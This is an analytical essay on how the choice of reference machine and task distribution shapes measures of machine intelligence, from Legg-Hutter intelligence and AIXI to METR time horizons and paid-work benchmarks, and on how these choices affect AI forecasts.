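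With ε = 0.01, AIXI starts out about 99% sure that the threat is real. Disobeying earns a reward only if the threat is empty, and that reward is at most 1, so the expected reward from disobeying is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. It also never learns that the threat is empty, because an empty threat looks identical to a real one until AIXI disobeys.

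For any policy that a computer can follow, there is a machine for measuring simplicity on which the policy scores within 0.01, or any smaller margin, of the maximum. Even a policy of doing nothing can therefore score almost as high as any other. In a game of predicting bits, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property doesn't depend on weights, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. Some environment reproduces that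 history and then gives full reward forever for A's action and none for B's. B does worse than A there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) says that algorithmic information theorists usually prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. No ranking of intelligence holds for every universal machine. If one policy beats another in some environment, the Pareto result provides an environment where the first policy loses, and Hibbard's construction can put half the weight on either environment.

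Leike and Hutter can even choose a machine that gives every policy the same score. Suppose an agent lives for m steps and has two possible actions. Every program on this machine begins with m bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action at each step where the corresponding bit is 1. Across all settings of these bits, the environment receives every sequence of actions equally often, whatever the agent does. The prior still covers every computable environment and favours short programs, but all policies tie, as they do under equal weights.

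Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". He proves that another kind of agent, which repeatedly picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, eventually does as well as the best policy in a broad class of environments. This guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. However, it applies only in the long run, so it can't be used to rank two systems after a limited time. Leike and Hutter had also warned that an agent can satisfy a similar guarantee by walking into a trap, since even the best policy can do little once in the trap.

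### Attempts to choose the machine

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the size of the reference machine, for example by the number of its states and symbols. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, suggests choosing the machine with the fewest states. Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also found that the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to the choice among natural machines.

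A size limit would exclude a machine with the rules of chess built in, but it would be less effective against the rigged machine behind the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter calculate the length of the interpreters needed between this machine and an ordinary one. With ε = 0.01, the rigged machine needs only seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the number ε, but a policy such as "always do nothing" is very short. Only a very strict limit would therefore exclude the rigged machine. The machine on which all agents tie is easier to exclude, because it needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, where m is the number of steps the agent lives. For an agent that lives for a million steps, that is a million bits.

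Leike and Hutter's main objection to limiting the length of the interpreters is that it depends on which ordinary machine someone chooses as the reference. Counting states and symbols avoids that choice, but only after someone has chosen Turing machines as the model of computation. A model with registers instead of a tape has no obvious equivalent of that count.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to derive weights for universal computers from how often they imitate one another. A universal computer that reads random bits will sometimes start to imitate another computer, which may then imitate a third, and so on. If this random walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer, the shares could serve as weights, and the computers imitated most often would be the natural ones. Müller showed that no stable shares exist by constructing an endless chain of universal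 computers in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches one, so the walk can move down the chain and never return. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful".

Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because the average needs weights on the machines, which are what Müller was looking for. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives what it calls a partial answer. If some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from experience, that class can't allow arbitrary weights on machines or on the priors they produce. This limits what a natural class could allow, but it doesn't identify one.

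Solomonoff's definition of a "universal" machine is stricter than Kolmogorov's, but it doesn't exclude Hibbard's machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) compares the two definitions. Kolmogorov's requires only that the machine's descriptions be as short as any other machine's, up to a constant. Solomonoff's requires that the machine can imitate any other machine when a string fixed for that machine comes before the program. Hibbard's machine meets Solomonoff's definition because the fixed string can begin with eight zeros.

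*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their favourite languages by supplying an interpreter. On this view, the choice of machine would matter little as long as the constants in the theory's proofs stay small.

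Agreeing on one machine would make scores comparable and stop people from changing machines after seeing the results, but it wouldn't show that the scores measure intelligence. Changing the machine can alter which of two agents scores higher, whereas changing the length of a metre, which is also a convention, can't alter which of two sticks is longer. A pattern that is simple on the agreed machine also isn't necessarily one we should expect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's odd colour "grue", for example, is simple in a language that has a word for it.

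Hibbard gives up on a neutral machine and asks for one that suits our world. He proposes an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic. Physicists describe the world mostly with numbers, and short programs that combine arithmetic with "if" statements usually respond to similar actions in similar ways. An agent can therefore learn from situations that are similar, but not identical, to its current one. He sets a maximum program length to keep the list of environments finite, and a minimum length to stop any one environment from dominating.

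This proposal at least gives a reason for the choice, which is that the weights resemble the physical world. But the original measure was supposed to work without such a judgement. Whether short programs in a numerical language resemble the world is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity.

### A test on one machine

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to find out how much the choice of reference machine matters in practice. They argue that an agent as powerful as AIXI would score well on any machine if it could first train on sample environments, but accept that the machine matters for more limited agents. They therefore built a working test on the first simple machine they chose.

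The machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. To create an environment, the test writes a BF program at random, one symbol at a time. Shorter programs are therefore more likely to appear, and the test doesn't have to calculate K. The program reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The test runs each program twice, the second time with the signs of the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

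Legg and Veness ran most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as they had expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of a standard learning method, and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. The ranking also depended on the length of the trials. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order.

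The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape, swapped the positions of the observation and the reward, or allowed more computation per step. They describe the test as only one data point, but are somewhat encouraged that this was the first machine they tried.

That encouragement is limited, because none of these changes altered the language itself. Legg and Veness expect that a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. The agents were also easy to rank, because some were extensions of others, and the more general agent would probably score higher on most reasonable machines. A harder test would compare agents with different strengths, such as a good planner that learns slowly and a fast learner that plans badly.

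The test also has restrictions that the theory does not. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action, and those that contained no instruction to read an input or write an output. Almost 40% of the remaining programs were at most ten symbols long. They found that programs of fewer than five symbols made rather dull environments, and they could not understand many of those with about 30 symbols.

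People may have no advantage in environments like these. Legg and Veness report a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which humans did no better than a simple learning algorithm. The test's environments were small networks of randomly connected states, and Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. A test that favours no human skill can score a person no higher than a program of a few dozen lines, and most people would see that as a reason to change the test.

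Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. In the extreme case, it could give every challenge its real-world probability. They chose a simple machine because a more complex one like this would be far harder to build.

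## Taking the tasks from physics, evolution and human abilities

Legg and Veness suggest giving every challenge its real-world probability, which requires finding out what those probabilities are. Some researchers have looked for them in the laws of physics, and others in the way intelligence evolved. A third approach starts from what people can do.

### Physics

No computer could store an arbitrary way of sorting even very small images, but neural networks can tell cats from dogs in million-pixel photographs with a few million numbers or fewer. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that this is possible because the data people care about come from physical processes, whose laws have an unusually simple form. The laws are local, meaning things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. They are of low order, meaning their formulas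 multiply only a few quantities together at a time, usually two to four. They are also often symmetric, so the same formula applies at every place and time.

Lin and colleagues use a microphone that records the air pressure at n moments to show how much these properties matter. A general formula for the probability of a recording could multiply any number of readings together, so it could have any number of parameters. Each property removes most of the remaining parameters.

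| Condition added | Parameters | With 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| At most two readings multiplied together | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring readings multiplied together | 2n | 2,000 |
| Same formula at every moment | 3 | 3 |

(Counting every type of term would give 3n and 4 in the last two rows, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Data can also look complicated when the process behind them is simple. In another example from Lin and colleagues, about ten numbers that describe the early universe determine the pattern of its background radiation, which a satellite records in about 10¹² measurements. To recover the ten numbers, a learner has to run the process backwards. Lin and colleagues prove that it can do this one step at a time without losing any information that the measurements still contain about the ten numbers. If each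 step is simple, a network with many layers can imitate the whole chain with relatively few parameters.

This rule admits photographs, sounds and scientific measurements. Lin and colleagues also include drawings, text and music, because they expect things people make to resemble the natural things that inspired them. The rule excludes nearly all mathematically possible functions. Igel and Toussaint apply a mild version of the same idea to altitude maps by ruling out changes that are too abrupt between neighbouring squares.

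Lin and colleagues caution that when a simple process generates some data but an observer sees only some of the variables, the pattern in what remains is usually complicated. Election forecasters, for example, see polls and prices but not what millions of voters are thinking. The physics argument is therefore much stronger for recognising a cat than for forecasting an election.

Whether a task can be learned also depends on the question asked about the data. Networks learn well to recognize whether a photograph contains a cat. But as far as anyone knows, no method can learn from examples to predict whether a cryptographic hash of the same file ends in 1. A laptop that computes the hash obeys the same local and symmetric laws as the cat, so excluding the hash task requires a reason other than physics, such as that few people would ever ask the question.

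Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) make a similar objection in *Why and When Can Deep*. They don't think physics explains why so many useful tasks have local structure, meaning that they can be computed by combining a few inputs at a time. Their counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies according to the state of its neighbours. The rule is local and the same everywhere, yet a large enough grid can run any computer program, so local laws alone don't guarantee simple tasks. Their theorems do show how useful local structure can be. For a function that combines eight inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, their formulas give about 100 million units for a network with one hidden layer and 700 for a deep one. These figures assume a permitted error of 0.1 and the least smoothness the theorems allow, and they ignore constant factors.

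Poggio and colleagues conjecture that the structure may come from the brain instead. A neuron can't connect to every point of an image, so brains have to use local methods, and these methods solved enough of the problems that mattered in evolution. People then notice and describe the problems that suit such a brain. If this is right, a list of "natural" tasks partly reflects the world and partly reflects whoever wrote it. The physical explanation still has supporters. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), for example, treats locality and compositionality (building complex functions out of simpler ones) as the two key principles of deep learning.

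### Are real data simple?

Researchers can test part of the physics argument by checking whether real data have short descriptions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues did this by using trained networks to compress labels in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024). Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images in ten equally common classes. Listing the labels takes about 33,200 bits. If a classifier gives each correct label a probability of 90%, someone who has the classifier needs only about 1,500 bits to recover all the labels. The labels are therefore compressible if the classifier takes less than about 31,700 bits to describe.

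Goldblum and colleagues found this kind of compression for most of the tables of data they tried and for two standard collections of small photographs. Randomly chosen labels could almost never be compressed this way, so these datasets are very unlike typical draws from the uniform distribution in the no free lunch theorems.

They also turned tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images, with one pixel for each column, and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still predicted well on new cases, even though neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated. This supports the idea that real data are simple, but suggests that locality does not fully explain why.

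Language models also favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned sequences exponentially lower probability as their shortest formula got longer. Even untrained versions of the older GPT-2, with random weights, produced simple repeating sequences more often than complicated ones.

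Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this preference in a case small enough to analyse closely. Their tasks were functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The network saw the correct output for 64 of the combinations and had to predict the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such set of examples, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64.

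Before training, they set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. They measured complexity by how well a standard compression method shortened the list of a function's 128 outputs. They then weakened this preference for simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. After training, the network with the stronger preference made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both networks did badly when it was very complex.

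Even the worse network produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. This bias was still too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Ten more bits means about 1,000 times as many functions, so a network has to make each of them about 1,000 times less likely for the two levels of complexity to be equally likely overall. The better network came close to this balance. In the version published in 2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues describe the two effects as cancelling exactly.

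Mingard and colleagues saw the same result with handwritten digits and small photographs, where networks with a weaker preference for simplicity made more mistakes. They infer that the success of neural networks in many sciences must reflect something deep about the natural world. This is reasonable for the problems on which networks succeed, but people choose which problems to try and which datasets to publish. They rarely build test datasets from random data such as lottery numbers, and a project that finds no pattern often goes unpublished. The datasets that Goldblum and colleagues compressed are therefore a sample of problems that people expected to be learnable.

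Evidence from outside machine learning is less open to this objection. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists systems in which random inputs produce mostly simple outputs, including the folding of RNA molecules and models of financial markets. In such systems the probability of an output x satisfies

$$P(x) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}$$

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, and a and b are constants for that system. Hibbard's defence of weighting environments by simplicity assumed that something like coin flips generates them, and these systems are evidence that some natural processes do work roughly like that. The formula gives only an upper limit, however, so a simple output can also be rare.

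A learner also needs more than a preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and fail on some simple problems that require repeating a step many times. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people kept preferring simpler explanations even when this hurt their performance, while certain artificial networks lost this preference. A network's preferences may therefore reflect the tasks it trained on more than the world in general.

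### The argument from a brain with many parts

Some people take the structure of the brain as evidence that real tasks have less in common than the physicists think. The brain has separate circuits for recognising faces, finding the way and many other jobs. When someone learns chess or the violin, the brain develops new circuits for that skill instead of applying a general problem-solver it already had. If the world were regular enough for one simple method to work everywhere, they argue, evolution would probably have produced a brain that used that method for everything instead of one with many specialised circuits.

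This is weak evidence about the world, because brains also have separate circuits for other reasons. Long connections take up space and energy, evolution has to modify existing brains, and, as Poggio and colleagues point out, a neuron can't connect to a whole image. A brain might therefore have many parts even in a very regular world.

The argument also fails to distinguish the method of learning from the skills it produces. The same procedure, possibly a simple one, may build both a chess circuit and a violin circuit. Similarly, Goldblum and colleagues point out that researchers once designed separate systems for images, speech and language, but now use transformers for all of them. A transformer may develop specialised parts during training, although nobody designed those parts for particular tasks.

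A better test would measure how much learning one skill speeds up learning another. Little transfer between distant fields would support the view that the world is a patchwork, whatever the brain's internal structure. But the result would again depend on which pairs of skills the researchers chose to compare.

### Evolution and the Darwin-Wallace distribution

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues propose testing intelligence in environments that contain other agents of similar intelligence, because intelligence evolved among other living things. They call the resulting weighting of environments the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the two naturalists who proposed natural selection. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) notes that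 an environment containing only the agent and a stone would hardly test social intelligence.

The construction starts at generation zero with two universal priors, one over environments that can hold any number of agents and one over the agents themselves. Simple environments and simple agents therefore start with the most weight. Each new generation updates both distributions. A tester can draw a test from a late generation by picking an environment and the agents to put in it.

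For example, suppose each generation multiplies an agent's weight by its average score. If scores stay the same, an agent that starts with a thousandth of its rival's weight but scores twice as high will overtake it after ten generations. An agent's weight would then depend less and less on its simplicity and more on its success among other agents.

The distribution is hard to compute partly because it starts from universal priors, which no program can calculate exactly. It is also hard because an agent's score depends on which other agents are present. With 1,000 agents and five places in an environment, there are more than eight trillion possible groups, and their scores may change in every generation. A tester could sample groups at random, but the sample could easily miss an agent that is rare at first and dominant later.

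The choice of reference machine is again a problem, now for both environments and agents. On a machine like Hibbard's, one environment could have half the initial weight, so the first generations would select agents that do well there. More generations might correct this or make it worse, because other agents would then have to interact with the ones selected.

Compared with a list of physical laws, the distribution gives more weight to bargaining, deception and cooperation, which were probably important in the evolution of human intelligence. It is less informative about problems that involve no other agents. Protein folding is a hard case, because a protein doesn't compete with anyone and none of our ancestors survived by working out how one folds.

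Testing agents against their equals also makes the scores difficult to interpret. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, two equally good players each expect half the points, whether they are beginners or far better than any human. Average scores could stay at 0.5 forever while the players kept improving, so a limit on scores in such a class of tasks doesn't imply a limit on intelligence.

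### Human experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses humans as the reference point. He considers skill a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would also help them learn many other skills. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks, given its initial knowledge and the amount of practice it had.

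Chollet restricts the tasks to those within human experience. He calls the ability to handle new tasks across this range "generality", and distinguishes it from "universality", which would cover every task that anyone could in practice tackle in our universe. To compare people and machines fairly, he also lists the knowledge that a test may take for granted, which covers things that humans seem to understand from birth or soon after, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles that rely only on this knowledge.

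Stating the assumed starting knowledge is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure, where the choice of machine hides a similar assumption. But the knowledge ARC assumes favours minds like ours. A system that understood sound far better than shapes would do badly on ARC's visual puzzles, however quickly it learned other things.

Chess is a hard case for using a human scope to support a human-relative limit, because it falls within human experience and computers still beat people at it. Chollet's measure can include chess without trouble, because it measures how efficiently a system learns rather than how well it plays.

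It is unclear whether echolocation belongs to the class. Bats find insects in the dark by listening for echoes, which no human can do nearly as well. Yet some blind people learn to avoid obstacles by clicking their tongues, and an engineer can build a device that turns ultrasound into a picture. Whether echolocation is within human experience therefore depends on how well a person must do it and which tools they may use.

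### Four scopes, and what counts as important

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI into four groups by scope. The table applies each scope to four hard cases to show how the scopes differ. It assumes that good echolocation would be useful and that building houses of cards is not important.

| Scope | Learning an arbitrary way of sorting images | Echolocating like a bat | Building a house of cards | Treating pneumonia |
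|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anything important | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anything humans can do | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anything important that humans can do | No | No | No | Yes |

They also sort the definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. Legg and Hutter's measure has the first scope. Hassabis, who argued with LeCun about general intelligence, has used the third scope, defining AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task that humans can. Definitions based on paid work have the fourth.

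Goldfeder and colleagues object that people who call human intelligence general are "circularly defining generality in human terms". This is a fair objection to anyone who argues that humans must be general because they can do everything humans do. It is less fair to Chollet, who openly chose a human scope and wrote that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but this disagreement is only about the word "general". A list of human tasks can be a good test, and the reasoning becomes circular only if someone uses success on the list as evidence that humans can do everything, or that nothing could do much better.

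Their own alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. This combines the third scope with part of the second. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they require a system to exceed humans only at the important things humans can do. A system that couldn't build a house of cards would fail the first version but might pass the second.

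Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined utility or said how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards. Both depend on people, so the definition still involves human judgment. However, people can value tasks that they can't do, such as predicting the shape of a protein without a computer, so the class is no longer limited to tasks within human ability. This avoids one kind of circularity, in which humans set both the tasks and the highest possible score, but human preferences still determine how much each task counts.

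They consider the exact definition of utility largely irrelevant to their argument. But they want to measure intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks, so if one system learns protein folding faster and another learns laundry folding faster, which one counts as more intelligent depends on how the tasks are weighted.

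## How the choice of tasks changes AI forecasts

Anyone who forecasts when AI will match people has to choose which tasks count. In 2026, a model can look nearly perfect or nearly useless at the same subject depending on the tasks chosen. But two scores may also differ because of the model, the date, the wording of a question or the *success threshold*, meaning how good, reliable and cheap a result has to be. A fair comparison has to account for these factors before attributing the difference to the tasks.

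### One model and two sets of mathematics problems

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, claims that Astra "saturates" the FrontierMath Tier 4 test with a score of 98%. The table in the same announcement gives 97.6%, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out. The test has 43 exceptionally difficult problems, two of them public, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI normally reports scores on the private problems, so 97.6% probably means 40 right out of 41.

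That same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra had solved 2 of 68 problems in a new test, or 3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved none, although it had scored about 88% on Tier 4 according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026).

Professors and postdocs wrote the Tier 4 problems as research projects of several weeks. They knew the answers, so the set contains only problems that somebody could solve. The new test uses questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had answered. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 of the 652 open problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a solution to any of them also had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

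Choosing only open problems also leaves out AI's earlier successes. Bloom estimates that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. If he had drawn up the list a year earlier, he might have included them, and AI's record on the list would now look better. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra can solve important problems in general.

The standard for success also differs. On Tier 4 a model has to give the right answer, but on the Erdős problems it has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Writing a proof in Lean can add a huge amount of work. An AI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

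All three rows of this table cover the same 68 problems, which makes the effect of the threshold easier to see.

| Who tried | Conditions | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, official run | One attempt per problem, at most $300 and 72 hours | 2 | 3% |
| Astra, all of Epoch's attempts | Repeated attempts, larger budgets, varied set-ups | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone, by October 29, 2026 | Any method, with or without AI | 17 | 25% |

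Each of the three extra solutions in the second row cost more than $300, so only the budget kept them out of the official run. More attempts did not help with the other 63 problems, on which Astra failed 172 times. Many solutions in the third row come from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. A forecaster who looked only at the official run might have expected these problems to stay unsolved much longer.

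Even this list implicitly gives some questions more weight than others. One of Erdős's favourite problems was to find the fewest colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the test has a separate conjecture for each number. Proving one would refute the other two, so a single discovery could earn three of the 68 points, more than Astra earned in the official run.

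### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the tasks AI can do, measured by how long a skilled human would take. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

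METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

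Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for recent models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

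From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. The tasks are the same, so whether progress looks fast or slow depends on how much failure the forecaster accepts. But the wide intervals make the comparison uncertain. One of METR's researchers also warns in METR (2026) that the curve has too few parameters to estimate the two horizons separately. Success on very long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the model has not become worse at short tasks.

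Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ in how hard they are for an AI system, and a horizon doesn't show this. A system built on GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A tester could therefore make GPT-5 appear able to do all two-hour tasks or none of them by choosing which third to test.

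### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. The suite introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people at least eight hours (METR, 2026). METR also requires a long task to be hard to divide up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

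Like most test designers, METR's researchers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. This keeps a test useful for longer, but it means the tasks are not a random sample of software work. A designer who expects models to improve at long coding jobs will write more of those and fewer tasks where nobody expects progress.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers fields other than software. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world was about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

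If horizons in both fields double at the same rate, a gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings. That is a delay of roughly two years if horizons double every four months, and three to four years if they double every seven months, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025. Two forecasters who agree about the speed of progress can therefore disagree by years about when AI will handle "day-long tasks" if one is thinking of code and the other of using a computer by sight.

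METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields, which is better evidence for a general trend than the software results alone. But some sets of tasks have no meaningful horizon. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly reflect how long the job takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. If success doesn't fall with length, β in the formula is zero and no task length marks the point where the model starts to fail.

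Even within METR's own suite, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the line on METR's chart assumes that future doublings of the horizon will be about as hard as past ones.

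The trend has also become harder to measure. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its analysis, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models were less affected than recent ones because the suite had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

### Tests compared with research inside AI companies

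METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. An employee usually knows the project and the people involved, and has to work out what a vague request means. A program can't check most of the results. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Data from AI companies now allow a rough comparison with METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam examined figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often their models succeed at real research tasks of different lengths. OpenAI released its first figures in September 2026 and a longer, more detailed series, based on an updated method, in November. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for impossible or ambiguous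 requests and for faulty tools. On METR's tasks, he puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about four hours.

These numbers come from different models and methods, so Naam uses scores on an index that combines many tests to estimate how OpenAI's and Google's models would do on METR's test. The estimates are 33 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google, which implies horizons of about nine hours and six hours on METR's test.

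Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled testers who are new to each task. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google. METR's error bars have usually covered a factor of two in either direction, and Naam's estimates add the error of extrapolating from an index. So the messiness of real work may have a much smaller effect than a factor of 33 suggests, though ten is the upper end of the range for expertise.

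Naam's claim about growth could do more damage to the forecasts. If insiders were always ten times as fast as METR's testers, the two horizons would differ in level but double at the same rate. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If this continues, the growth rate depends on the class of tasks, as the level does.

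Four months at one company is too short to establish that. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers who trust a model more are likely to give it vaguer and harder work. A 30-minute task in October might then be harder than a 30-minute task in June, and a flat success rate could hide real progress. OpenAI could check this by giving new models a fixed sample of old requests.

### Paid work

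Two tests of paid work give very different results for the same model. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index a month later. When the tests launched, GPT-5 matched or beat a human professional on 38.8% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects to an acceptable standard. Newer models do better on both, so these scores are useful for comparing the tests but are a poor guide to current AI.

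GDPval used national statistics to choose its occupations. It took the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy and selected occupations in each that have high total wages and consist mainly of computer work. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Experienced professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or building a spreadsheet. Total wages helped determine which occupations were included, but all 44 have the same weight in the full set.

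The Remote Labor Index draws its 240 projects from the freelance market. Most came from freelancers who had already done the job for pay, so the benchmark's designers had the original instructions, the files and the finished work. Many projects involve video, animation, architecture, audio or game design. The average project took a person about 29 hours, compared with about seven for a GDPval task.

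GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have fairly similar success thresholds. In GDPval, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and a tie counts as success for the AI. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The rules differ somewhat, since a document can win a comparison and still be unusable, but this probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 38.8% and 1.7%.

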